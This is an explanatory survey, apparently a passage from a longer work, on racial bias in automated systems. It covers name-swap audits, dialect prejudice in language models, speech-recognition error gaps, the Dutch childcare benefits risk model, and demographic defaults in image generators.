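A name can suggest a person's age and region as well as their race and social class, and Keita and colleagues cite research showing that people also infer education, income and citizenship from names. Using several names per group helps separate race from these other signals, especially if the names vary in the class and age they suggest. It cannot separate them fully if the typical names of two groups differ on average in these signals.

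A single unusual name can also create a false pattern. In the pain audit, the model Gemma 3 seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's. The difference came almost entirely from one of the two white male names, Greg Baker. Other patients' ratings were on average 0.13 points higher than his, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. An audit that used Greg Baker as its only white male name could have reported a bias against white men.

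The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu raise the more basic objection that nobody can switch a person's race while keeping everything else about the person fixed. Kohler-Hausmann made this argument in a 2019 law review article, and the two made a related argument about sex and machine learning in 2020.

The objection starts from the view that race is a social construct. On this view, being Black in the United States partly consists of having a certain position in society, which includes how institutions treat a person and how others interpret their behaviour. A researcher therefore could not hold these things constant while changing "race itself", because without them there would be no racial category left to change.

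For résumés, the objection means that the same line may mean different things for applicants of different races. Morehouse College is a common choice for Black students but an unusual one for a white student. A degree from an elite university may also be more impressive if the applicant had to overcome discrimination to earn it. An auditor who treats two résumés as equal has therefore already judged which facts count as qualifications and which are part of the applicant's race. That judgement is partly moral, and the experiment's results cannot settle it.

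Defenders of the method can reply that switching only the name is enough to show unequal treatment. According to Gaebler and colleagues, such tests assume that otherwise identical people from different groups should receive similar decisions. If a model rejects Lakisha Washington and accepts Emily Walsh with the same application, it has treated them unequally because of something irrelevant to the job. This is evidence of disparate treatment if the model is responding to the race the name suggests. Even if it is responding to class instead, the name can act as a proxy that disadvantages Black applicants.

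The reply succeeds for that limited purpose. An employer has no good reason to let a first name decide who gets an interview, whatever philosophers conclude about race. But the objection is right that a gap of two percentage points between names is not "the effect of being Black" on an applicant's chances, because it leaves out all the ways racial inequality affected the application before the model read it.

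A model that passes a name-swap test may still reject Black applicants more often. When Gaebler's team removed names and pronouns from real teaching applications, the differences in selection rates between groups barely changed. The résumés and interview transcripts still contained the applicants' own words, and the way people write or speak can also suggest their race.

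## Language models that judge people by dialect

Language models that treat applicants with Black and white names almost alike can still judge people harshly for writing in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. In one test of 19 models, rewriting a short text in the dialect lowered the share of answers that called its writer hireable by about 31 percentage points. Replacing a white name with a Black one raised that share by about 3 points.

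### A dialect with its own grammar

African American English, also called African American Vernacular English, has grammatical rules, as standard English does. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) describes several of them. Speakers can leave out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", but only where standard English allows a contraction such as "she's". They keep the "is" in "I know how happy she is" because standard English doesn't allow "she's" there. The verb "be" can mark a habit, so "She be happy" means she is usually happy. Speakers also often drop the final consonant of words like "test", as do speakers of other kinds of English.

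Many Americans hear African American English as a sign of race. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which listeners recognized speakers of the dialect as Black more often than chance would predict. In another experiment it cites, people found a Black speaker's alibi less trustworthy when the speaker used the dialect. The dialect can therefore act as a proxy for race, though an imperfect one, since many Black Americans don't speak it or use it only in some settings.

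### The same message in two dialects

Sociolinguists study attitudes to dialects by playing people recordings of the same content in two dialects and asking what the speakers are like. Hofmann and colleagues adapted this method to language models as a kind of matched-pair audit. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a standard English translation. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up". They also used unpaired tweets, which differ in topic as well as dialect.

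The researchers put each tweet into a sentence such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be" and recorded how probable the model found different adjectives as the next word. For the paired tweets, the score of an adjective x is

q(x) = the average over all pairs of log [P(x | dialect version) ÷ P(x | standard version)].

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after the dialect version and 1% after the standard one, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69, to the score. A score of zero means dialect makes no difference. The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, of which GPT-4 was the newest.

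Hofmann and colleagues compared the results with a series of surveys, begun in 1933, in which Americans chose adjectives to describe ethnic groups. The adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the five most common choices for Black people in 1933 and 1951. Agreement was weakest with the 2012 survey. They conclude that the models' stereotypes are more negative than any ever recorded in people. However, the surveys asked about Black people in general, and people asked about the writers of the tweets used to test the models might have been just as harsh.

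The models also matched writers to 84 occupations. The jobs they linked least to the dialect, such as professor, psychologist and economist, mostly require a degree, while those they linked most to it included cook, soldier and guard. Across the models, occupations more strongly linked to the dialect tended to have lower prestige. An earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), gives results for each model. The relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance for GPT-3.5, which mainly linked the dialect to music and entertainment.

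In two imaginary trials, the only evidence was a tweet that had nothing to do with a crime. In the first, the tweet's writer was accused of an unspecified crime, and the model chose whether to convict or acquit. In the second, the writer had committed murder, and the model chose between life in prison and death. The table shows the share of tweets that led to the harsher outcome.

| | Convicted, dialect | Convicted, standard English | Death sentence, dialect | Death sentence, standard English |
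|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models tested | 68.7% | 62.1% | 27.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |

The gaps remained when the researchers looked only at paired tweets, so differences in topic do not explain them. A few of the smaller models showed no gap or a gap in the opposite direction. No court decides cases this way, and a model in a real trial would have much more information than a tweet. The experiment isolates the effect of dialect but can't show how large that effect would be alongside actual evidence.

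### What human feedback changed

Hofmann and colleagues call a stereotype overt if a model shows it when the prompt names a race, and covert if dialect alone triggers it. Their central finding is that the usual training against racism improved the overt stereotypes but left the covert ones in place.

"AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect" compares GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on people's ratings of its answers. When the models were asked about Black people, GPT-3's top adjectives included "aggressive", "loud" and "radical", while GPT-3.5's included "brilliant", "passionate" and "musical". On a scale from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable), the average rating of the top five adjectives rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For writers of African American English, the average was −1.15 with GPT-3 and −1.03 with GPT-3.5,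 a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-3.5's top adjectives for these writers were "lazy", "aggressive" and "dirty".

This comparison covers only one pair of models, and their training may have differed in other ways. But larger models also showed weaker overt stereotypes and stronger covert ones, even though they were better at processing the dialect. A developer who tested only for overt stereotypes about Black people would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

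The feedback process may be part of the reason. Developers usually train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to score well with it. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models often scored texts in African American English below equivalent texts in mainstream English. The reward models were also, on average, 4 percentage points less accurate at predicting people's preferences when the texts were in the dialect. Training with such a reward model would teach a language model to avoid the dialect.

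### Dialect bias in newer models

The covert bias has persisted in later models. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 by having them rate the same paired tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. All three gave the dialect versions worse ratings. The gaps were mostly small or moderate when a model rated one tweet at a time, and generally grew when it rated both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was about 50% larger. This is a concern for hiring, where an employer may ask a model to rank candidates against one another.

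Naming each tweet's dialect widened the gaps for two of the three models in the side-by-side test, but narrowed them for two when each tweet appeared alone. Kondapally and colleagues see a conflict with the earlier finding that overt stereotypes are milder, but the two results are compatible because Hofmann's team named a race and Kondapally's team named a dialect. A model can learn to describe Black people favorably and still produce negative judgments about a named dialect.

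### Nineteen models, judged by name and by dialect

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) reports the largest of these tests. Researchers and companies increasingly use language models to label texts, for example as angry or professional. Törnberg collected about 4.15 million such judgments from 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, between January and March 2026.

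The first experiment used 200 names and 211 short, bland introductions, such as "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." The models answered 39 yes-or-no questions about each person, and Törnberg compared the share of "yes" answers for white names with the share for Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic names.

The models associated each group with a different set of traits. With Black names, 18 of the 19 models were less likely to call the person self-disciplined, by an average of 6.0 percentage points across all models. Eighteen were more likely to call the person gossipy (1.9 points) and aggressive (1.2). With Asian names, most models were more likely to call the person intelligent (4.3) and creative (2.6), but less likely to call them confident (3.6), sociable (4.0) or a leader (3.2). Törnberg compares this to the "bamboo ceiling", the barrier that keeps Asian Americans out of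 senior jobs despite a reputation for ability. With Hispanic names, models were more likely to call the person both intelligent and poor.

The exception was hiring, where all 19 models were more likely to call people with Arab and Black names hireable than people with white names. The average gap was 7.6 points for Arab names and 3.1 points for Black names. This agrees with the résumé tests that found a preference for minority applicants.

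Most of these gaps are small, and only 116 of the 2,964 individual comparisons were statistically significant after correction. The fact that so many models lean the same way is stronger evidence. But the models were all tested on the same names, so an oddity in the list could have skewed all their results the same way. The Black women's names include Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which may also suggest an older person, and the Arab men's names include Rajesh, which is usually Indian.

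For the second experiment, Törnberg wrote 15 introductions and 20 confrontational messages in standard English and converted them into African American English, leaving out names and any mention of race. The table shows the change in the share of "yes" answers, in percentage points, averaged over the 19 models.

| Question about the text or its writer | Black name instead of white | African American English instead of standard |
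|---|---|---|
| Professional tone? | −0.9 | −77.4 |
| Educated speaker? | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Hireable? | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Self-disciplined? | −6.0 | −14.8 |

A gap of 77 points would mean, for example, that a model labeled 90 of 100 standard English texts professional but only about 13 of 100 texts in the dialect. The gap was at least 14.5 points in every model and reached 98.8 in one. Sixteen models were also less likely to label the dialect's writers intelligent, and 18 were more likely to label the messages toxic. Llama 4 Maverick associated the writer with drug use in 27% of its answers about the dialect, compared with 0.4% for standard English.

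The size of these gaps is less certain than their direction. Törnberg used only 15 introductions and added dialect features systematically, perhaps more densely than people use them. Hofmann's team had found that sentences with more dialect features evoke stronger stereotypes. The models also received the texts in batches of ten that mixed both dialects, and Kondapally's results suggest that such comparisons widen the gap.

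Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias that auditors can easily see, such as a lower score for Lakisha than for Emily, but missed the bias triggered by a person's grammar. As with the résumé tests, the results fit this explanation but don't test it. Companies have also replaced many of these models since March.

### Straattaal: people and models compared

The pattern extends beyond English. Straattaal, or "street language", is a way of speaking Dutch that developed in cities with many migrants from Turkey, Morocco, Suriname and the Dutch Antilles. It borrows words such as *doekoe* (money). Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, compared what 83 Dutch speakers and seven language models associate with it.

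The human participants sorted words and names as quickly as they could using two keys. They were faster when Straattaal words shared a key with names such as Mohamed and Samira than with names such as Thomas and Laura. The models received a list of Straattaal and standard Dutch words and two names, one from each group, and assigned every word to one of the names. A score of 1 means every choice followed the stereotype, and 0 means no overall tendency.

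Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80, so roughly nine in ten of their choices followed the stereotype. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.67, and Qwen3-30B scored only 0.05. Some of the newest and most capable models had the strongest associations, perhaps because they know Straattaal better. Size alone does not explain the ranking, since the smaller of two Gemma 3 models scored higher than the larger.

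When 40 other people did a written version of the models' task, they scored 0.84. In most of their tests every answer followed the stereotype, which suggests that they had noticed the pattern and applied it on purpose. Oldenhof and colleagues therefore doubt that the task measures "implicit" attitudes, which is psychologists' term for automatic reactions. Similar caution applies to the word "covert" in the American studies, which describes a prompt that doesn't mention race and is not evidence of a hidden belief inside the model.

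Associating a dialect with a group is different from looking down on it. The 83 people rated Straattaal 44 points more negatively than standard Dutch on a 100-point scale, while the average gap was 10 points for GPT-5.1 and 6 for Claude. The models' gaps were smaller partly because some prompts told them to answer as Straattaal users, and they then rated Straattaal more favorably than standard Dutch.

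### Prejudice, or a report of prejudice?

When a model links Straattaal to migrant families, the link partly reflects who developed Straattaal. A similar defence of the American results is that the models' outputs reflect how society hears a dialect and don't amount to an endorsement of that view. A prompt such as "People who say this tend to be" can be read as a question about common opinion. The defence is weaker for the trials, where the prompts were about what sentence the defendant *should* get. Even as a description of common opinion, the adjectives are outdated, closer to the opinions Americans expressed in 1933 than to those of 2012.

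The distinction makes no difference to an applicant whom a model rejects, but it matters to a linguist who uses a model to study attitudes and wants it to report prejudice accurately. It could also affect the remedy, since clearer instructions might be enough to stop a model from reporting other people's views. Kondapally and colleagues found that instructions to be fair often reduced the gaps, but not reliably. Training Llama 3.1 to score both versions alike narrowed the gaps for some traits and widened them for others.

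Another possibility is that the models react to informal or unusual English of any kind. Hofmann's team tested this by measuring how much a text raised the scores of the 1933 stereotypes compared with other adjectives. The result was 0.097 for tweets in African American English, or about a 10% increase in relative probability. It was 0.048 for standard tweets with random errors, and an invented mistake, "he am going", had no such effect. In another set of texts, the results were 0.029 for African American English, 0.015 for Appalachian English and 0.006 for Indian English.

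Informality alone cannot explain the stereotyping, at least in GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the only models included in these comparisons. "She finna help" evoked the stereotypes more than "she's gonna help", which is also informal. "Finna" also had about twice the effect of "fixin to", a phrase with the same meaning that is typical of the American South. The evidence is uneven even among these three models, because in RoBERTa, Indian English evoked the stereotypes almost as strongly as African American English did.

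Törnberg's experiment had no such control. Its largest gaps were on tone and educated speech, which are partly matters of style, while the gap on whether the writer had attended university was only 6 points. Much of the 77-point gap may therefore reflect judgments about formality. The 31-point gap in hireability could still be harmful. An employer hiring an editor has a reason to test for standard English, but using the same test to hire warehouse staff could amount to disparate impact.

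### Speech recognition

With spoken dialect, errors can arise before a language model judges anything, because software first has to turn the speech into text. These errors are usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems and found error rates about twice as high for Black speakers as for white speakers. The gap was as large when both groups said identical phrases, so the main fault lay in how the systems processed sound rather than in unfamiliar vocabulary.

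*Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) later tested a general-purpose Amazon transcriber on conversations between patients and nurses during home visits. The median error rate was 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, according to the review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*. Both rates are too high for a nurse to rely on the transcripts.

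*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 and found that the gap between mainstream US English and minority accents was not reliably shrinking. Most of those accents belonged to people who speak English as a second language, so the result is only indirect evidence about Black Americans.

Mojarad and Tang looked for the causes in 10,036 utterances by 223 African American speakers. Leaving out "is" or "are" raised the error rate of the whole utterance, while dropping a final consonant mainly affected the word itself. Larger or better-trained versions of the same system made fewer errors overall, but the effect of these two features did not consistently shrink. The sample had no white speakers, so the study did not measure how large the racial gap is now. The findings suggest that developers should train on recordings with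 these features instead of relying on larger systems.

Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that speech recognition errors made African American users feel like outsiders, and that many changed the way they spoke so that the software would understand them.

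## Welfare fraud detection: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013, the Dutch tax authorities began using a computer model to choose which applications for childcare benefit staff should check. For years, one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the authorities had on official record. The model became part of a scandal in which officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

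### The benefit and the hunt for fraud

Parents who work or study in the Netherlands can have part of their childcare costs reimbursed. The share is up to 96% for low-income families and 33.3% for high-income ones, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The state pays in advance and calculates the final amount later, so parents may have to return some of the money.

From 2011, the government pursued benefit fraud more aggressively. The pressure grew when it emerged that a criminal group had registered people from Bulgaria at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home. The tax authorities also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to pay for the new detection methods, which gave them a reason to reclaim as much as possible.

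A missing signature or a small shortfall in the parent's own contribution was enough for officials to reclaim the whole benefit. If two families each spent €15,000 a year on childcare and forgot a signature, a low-income family reimbursed at 96% would owe €14,400, and a high-income family about €5,000. When parents they had labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, officials also assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let the parents pay in instalments. Some families lost their homes. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned the next month.

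### How the model used nationality

The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) investigated the model in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020). The tax authorities trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. It compared each new application with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare provider, and assigned a risk score from 0 to 1. Staff then checked the applications with the highest scores.

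One indicator recorded whether the applicant was Dutch. Not being Dutch raised the score, whatever the person's nationality, but could not produce a high score by itself. The model counted people with Dutch and another nationality as Dutch. Staff could not see which indicators had led the model to select an application, so they could not tell whether nationality had been decisive. Parents who asked what was wrong with their applications often got no answer, according to Amnesty International.

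The tax authorities told the regulator in 2017 that they did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In 2019, the director of the benefits office admitted that this statement had been wrong or incomplete. The authorities had removed the nationality indicator in October 2018 because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors.

Nationality affects who can receive the benefit, because foreigners must be living in the Netherlands lawfully. But the nationality indicator treated a German registered in Amsterdam, who met this condition, the same as someone with no right to stay. The data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory because the tax authorities could have used a less intrusive indicator that combined nationality with local registration or a residence permit.

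### Officials' own searches by nationality

Officials also searched for people by nationality without using the model. Tax inspectors had found false claims for charitable gifts in the tax returns of 120 to 150 people, all submitted from an internet address linked to a Ghanaian organization in Amsterdam. In response, benefits staff retrieved the records of all 6,047 childcare benefit applicants with Ghanaian nationality in January 2014. They found no clear link between nationality and abuse, according to their own summary. Amnesty International writes that the inspectors' findings led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants. But the tax authorities told the regulator that they had not investigated these applicants further. The regulator could not confirm this.

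A month later, staff retrieved the records of 363 Bulgarian applicants after two identity numbers from an earlier fraud case became active again. They considered 246 of these people risky and decided to send them letters.

Officials also referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest", according to Amnesty International. Staff selected these families by hand. People from the Dutch Caribbean generally have Dutch nationality, so the model's nationality indicator would not have raised their scores.

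### How selective checking confirms itself

Checking one group more often finds more errors in that group, even if its members make mistakes at the same rate as everyone else. In an invented example with two groups, an office can check 500 applications a year, and one in ten applications from each group contains an error.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications each year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
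| Applications with an error | 100 | 100 |
| Checked in year 1 | 300 | 200 |
| Errors found in year 1 | 30 | 20 |
| Apparent error rate | 3% | 2% |
| Checked in year 2 | 500 | 0 |
| Errors found in year 2 | 50 | 0 |

After the first year, the developers train a model on all 2,000 applications, counting every unchecked one as correct. The model associates non-Dutch applicants with more errors, so it selects only them for the next year's checks. All the errors staff then find are among non-Dutch applicants, which appears to confirm the model's predictions. Yet the office finds 50 errors each year, so targeting one group has not helped it find more.

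Dividing the errors found in the first year by the number of checks would have revealed the mistake, since the error rate is 10% for both groups. This calculation works here because staff choose randomly whom to check within each group and apply the same standard to everyone. Continuing to check a random sample of all applications is a more reliable safeguard. Rearrest data have a similar weakness, because they depend on where police look.

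The Dutch tax authorities kept adding new examples of correct and incorrect applications to their model's training data. If the model had selected most of these applications, it could have reinforced its own errors in this way. The effect would have been less extreme than in the table, because the model used dozens of indicators. Any such cycle also did not keep nationality in the model permanently, since retraining eventually led the tax authorities to drop it.

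### How much of the harm came from the model?

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens), which hears discrimination complaints, compared how often the tax authorities' methods affected people of foreign and Dutch origin. The table shows the results from *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?* A figure of 2 means that people of foreign origin were affected twice as often as people of Dutch origin, relative to their numbers among benefit recipients.

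| | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before the final award | 1.6 | 1.19 |
| Selection for a high benefit amount | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| Selection by the risk model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Investigation by the fraud team | 16.10 | Team disbanded |
| Label of intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |

The rule in the second row selected people who received large benefits. It didn't use nationality, but still selected people of foreign origin far more often. Families with low incomes receive larger benefits, so the amount could act as a proxy for origin. Removing nationality from the model would probably not have closed its gap. A later government analysis found that another indicator in the model, concerning the age of a person's citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect. If this indicator measured how long someone had held the number, recent immigrants would stand out.

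The largest gap came from the fraud team, which mainly investigated childcare organizations and the parents who used them. If an organization served mostly one immigrant community, suspicion of the organization extended to that community. The ratios do not adjust for income or type of childcare, so they cannot show how much of any gap these factors explain.

The benefits agency studied what happened to the people the model had selected in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). The model selected about 26,000 childcare applications and 67,000 rent benefit applications from more than 80,000 people. About 5,500 of these people are recognized victims of the scandal. The government had already compensated 19,000 parents by June 2021, so the model must have selected fewer than a third of the victims.

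Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of the selected applications. An honest parent could lose the benefit by failing to send the right papers, so this rate does not prove that the model was good at finding fraud. In a sample of 600 childcare applications selected by the model, 221 parents did not fully answer a letter asking for information, and 71 of them got a reminder. Among 600 applications selected for their high benefit amounts, 197 parents did not fully answer, and 14 of them got a reminder.

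The agency found no sign that staff treated people selected by the model more harshly than others. Its own employees examined the files, although two outside professors reviewed the method and results. The findings suggest that staff treated people harshly whether or not the model had selected them. The study did not examine whether the model should have selected these people, so it does not rule out that the selection was unfair.

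Amnesty International says that selection led to the suspension of payments. The agency disagrees. It says that selection delayed payments on new applications, but that families already receiving the benefit continued to get the old amount during the check.

The model influenced which parents were checked, and the repayment rules made a failed check ruinous. If officials had responded to a missing signature by asking for one, most selected parents would have faced little more than some paperwork. The unequal selection and the harsh repayment rules were separate problems, so neither better predictions nor fairer rules alone would have fixed both.

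### Nationality, national origin, ethnicity and race

Nationality is legal membership of a state, while national origin is the country that a person or their family comes from. A woman born in Amsterdam to Ghanaian parents may have Dutch nationality, Ghanaian national origin and Akan ethnicity, and other people may see her as Black. The childcare model would have classified her as Dutch and a white German neighbour as non-Dutch.

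A rule about nationality can discriminate by ethnicity. If 30 of 100 applicants from ethnic minorities and 2 of 100 other applicants lack Dutch nationality, an indicator for non-Dutch nationality raises the scores of 15 times as many minority applicants as other applicants. This could be disparate impact, and also disparate treatment if officials chose the indicator because they distrusted certain ethnic groups.

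The European Union's Race Equality Directive, adopted in 2000, bans direct and indirect discrimination by racial or ethnic origin, including in social protection. It does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality. Governments sometimes have good reasons for such differences, for example when they limit a benefit to people with close enough ties to the country. But the exclusion makes it harder to challenge a nationality rule that mainly affects ethnic minorities.

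EU case law only partly separates nationality from ethnic origin. The Court of Justice describes ethnic groups as marked by common nationality, religion, language, culture and traditions. But it ruled in the 2017 *Jyske Finans* case that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin. Outside EU law, the European Court of Human Rights accepts different treatment based only on nationality if there are "very weighty reasons" for it.

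These distinctions help explain why two Dutch bodies reached different conclusions. The data protection authority found discrimination by nationality, but not enough evidence of racial discrimination. The authority had not established that the tax authorities intended to distinguish people by ethnicity or could have foreseen that they would. The Institute examined race because the Dutch Equal Treatment Act allows it to hear complaints of racial discrimination in social protection. Under the act, race includes descent. The Institute found the gaps large or persistent enough to presume indirect discrimination. In individual complaints, the tax authorities must therefore prove that they did not discriminate unlawfully.

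The findings are compatible because the data protection authority looked at the purpose and foreseeable effects of using nationality, while the Institute measured the results of whole procedures. Amnesty International goes further and calls the model racial profiling, arguing that its use of nationality reflected a belief that some ethnic groups were more likely to commit fraud. The "Antillean nest" remark is stronger evidence of such a belief than the model's indicator, which treated Ghanaians and Germans alike.

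### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer model, called Smart Check, to help staff decide which applications for welfare benefits to investigate. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that the model calculated a risk score from information such as family composition, income, assets and earlier claims. An investigator then examined the applications it flagged.

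Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, investigated the project in 2025 with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city had limited the model to 15 criteria that it did not consider sensitive. It also chose a type of model that shows how much each criterion adds to a score, information that users of the childcare model did not have. In early tests, Smart Check still wrongly flagged migrants and men more often than others. The developers then gave some past cases in the training data more weight and others less, to weaken the patterns behind the bias.

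In a 2023 pilot with new applications, Smart Check's bias reversed, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. Reweighting balances the cases a model learns from, but new applicants may differ from those in the old cases. The pymetrics hiring models may have had the same problem. Smart Check also did not clearly outperform the city's staff, so Amsterdam dropped it. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists September 2023 as the end date.

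People involved disagreed about whether such a model could ever be acceptable, according to an account of the investigation on the Rainforest Journalism Fund website. Paul de Koning, a consultant who worked on Smart Check, saw it as progress towards a fairer and more transparent system. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate, thought no technical change could remove the risk to people's rights. The failure of one correction in the pilot does not prove de Zwart's claim, but it shows why a city needs to test a corrected model on new applicants before relying on it.

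The people a model assesses might not trust it even if it were fairer. In the study the Max Planck Society describes, a hypothetical right of appeal increased trust in welfare AI only slightly, and the people affected still rejected the technology.

### Compensation and policy since the scandal

The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent whom officials had wrongly accused of fraud. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward. Amnesty International objected that the scheme did not compensate anyone for the discrimination itself. In December 2024, the benefits agency still considered it an open question whether people should be compensated for the model's use.

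The agency permanently stopped using the model in July 2020 because it did not comply with data protection law. In 2021, the Institute published *Discriminatie door risicoprofielen*, a framework for judging when risk profiles discriminate. The Dutch interior ministry has also examined whether to extend the Equal Treatment Act, which already covers benefits, to more government decisions. In May 2026, a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times.

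## Image generators and the depiction of race

Text-to-image models make pictures from written prompts. A prompt can mention a doctor without specifying a race, but a realistic picture of the doctor's face has to show skin, hair and features, so the model fills in details that the user left open. If it nearly always fills them in the same way, it can cause representational harms.

### How a model fills in what a prompt leaves out

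Stable Diffusion, an openly available model released in 2022, learned from a huge number of captioned pictures from the web. During training, developers add random noise to each picture, and the model learns to predict that noise using the caption. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the prompt. The prompt "a doctor" doesn't specify race or gender, so the race and gender of the person in the picture depend on the random starting noise and on what training pictures captioned "doctor" usually looked like.

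If 70 of 100 training pictures of doctors show white men, the model may well draw doctors as white men more than 70% of the time. This is partly because most systems boost the influence of the prompt at each step of generating a picture, which makes pictures match the prompt better but also makes them more alike.

### The early audits

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 pictures for each prompt, such as "A photo of the face of a housekeeper". "An attractive person" produced faces with features such as pale skin and blue eyes. "A thug" and "a poor person" produced dark-skinned faces, and "a terrorist" produced brown faces with dark hair and beards.

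People in generated images have no racial identity to report, so an audit can only measure how they look. Bianchi and colleagues used an existing image model to classify the generated faces, and compared the results for ten occupations with US labour statistics. The model classified 99% of the pictures of software developers as white, while 56% of US software developers identified as white. The comparison mixes appearance with self-reported identity, but that mismatch probably doesn't explain a gap of 43 percentage points.

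Rewording the prompt did not reliably prevent stereotyped images. A request for an Ethiopian man and his car produced a scene of poverty, while the same request for an American man did not. Adding "wealthy" to such prompts did not always change the result.

Bloomberg journalists reached similar conclusions in *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023), after analysing more than 5,000 Stable Diffusion pictures. According to their summary in the AI Incident Database, 70% of the pictures of fast-food workers showed people with darker skin, although 70% of US fast-food workers are white. Only 3% of the pictures of judges showed women, compared with 34% of real US judges. For "inmate", the pictures showed five darker-skinned people for every lighter-skinned one, although the journalists reported that people of colour make up less than half of US prisoners. That last figure is correct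 only if most Hispanic prisoners are counted as white. Bloomberg also measured skin tone, which matches official racial categories poorly.

In *Stable Bias* (2023), Sasha Luccioni and colleagues studied three image generators without assigning racial labels to the portraits. They asked the models for portraits of people of named ethnicities and genders, grouped these by visual similarity, and checked which groups the models' portraits of people in various occupations resembled. The occupational portraits partly followed US labour statistics but underrepresented marginalized groups.

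Naming a nationality in a prompt can bring out other stereotypes. Researchers at the University of Washington used a program that detects sexualized images to score pictures from Stable Diffusion. Pictures of a woman from Venezuela scored 0.77, compared with 0.16 for a woman from the United Kingdom and 0.13 for a woman from Japan. An audit that only counted how many women of each group appeared would have missed this difference.

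### What newer models draw

Image generators have become much more realistic since 2023, but the people they depict when a prompt doesn't mention race can still be overwhelmingly white. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, as available in January 2026. Each model produced 400 pictures for each of four prompts: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", all with the word "photorealistic". The table shows how the face-analysis program DeepFace classified the 1,600 pictures from each model.

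| | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| White | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Latino or Hispanic | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Middle Eastern | 1.4% | 0% |
| Black | 0% | 2.4% |
| Asian | 0% | 0.4% |
| Women | 93.7% | 29.4% |

The two models had almost the same racial default but opposite gender defaults. GPT's gender default depended on the wording of the prompt. Men appeared in 99.2% of its pictures of "a human being" but 27.5% of its pictures of "someone". The share of white faces stayed stable across the prompts.

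DeepFace is unreliable at classifying faces. It misclassified most of the women cricketers from South Asia and the West Indies, though that test concerned gender, not race. Many of Gemini's faces had medium skin tones, so a human viewer might not have called all of them white. Still, DeepFace's errors could have hidden real variety only if it had misclassified every Black and Asian face in 1,600 Gemini pictures.

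*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared how four generations of Stable Diffusion depicted 20 occupations, but it measured only gender. All four underrepresented women relative to the US workforce, by 20 to 46 percentage points on average. For example, women make up 46% of US cleaners, but 80% to 92% of the pictures of cleaners showed men. This study also relied on DeepFace, which tends to mistake women for men, so the true gaps may be smaller. Bianchi and colleagues had found only feminine-looking faces for "a person cleaning", which also suggests that results depend on the exact prompt and on who or what classifies the faces.

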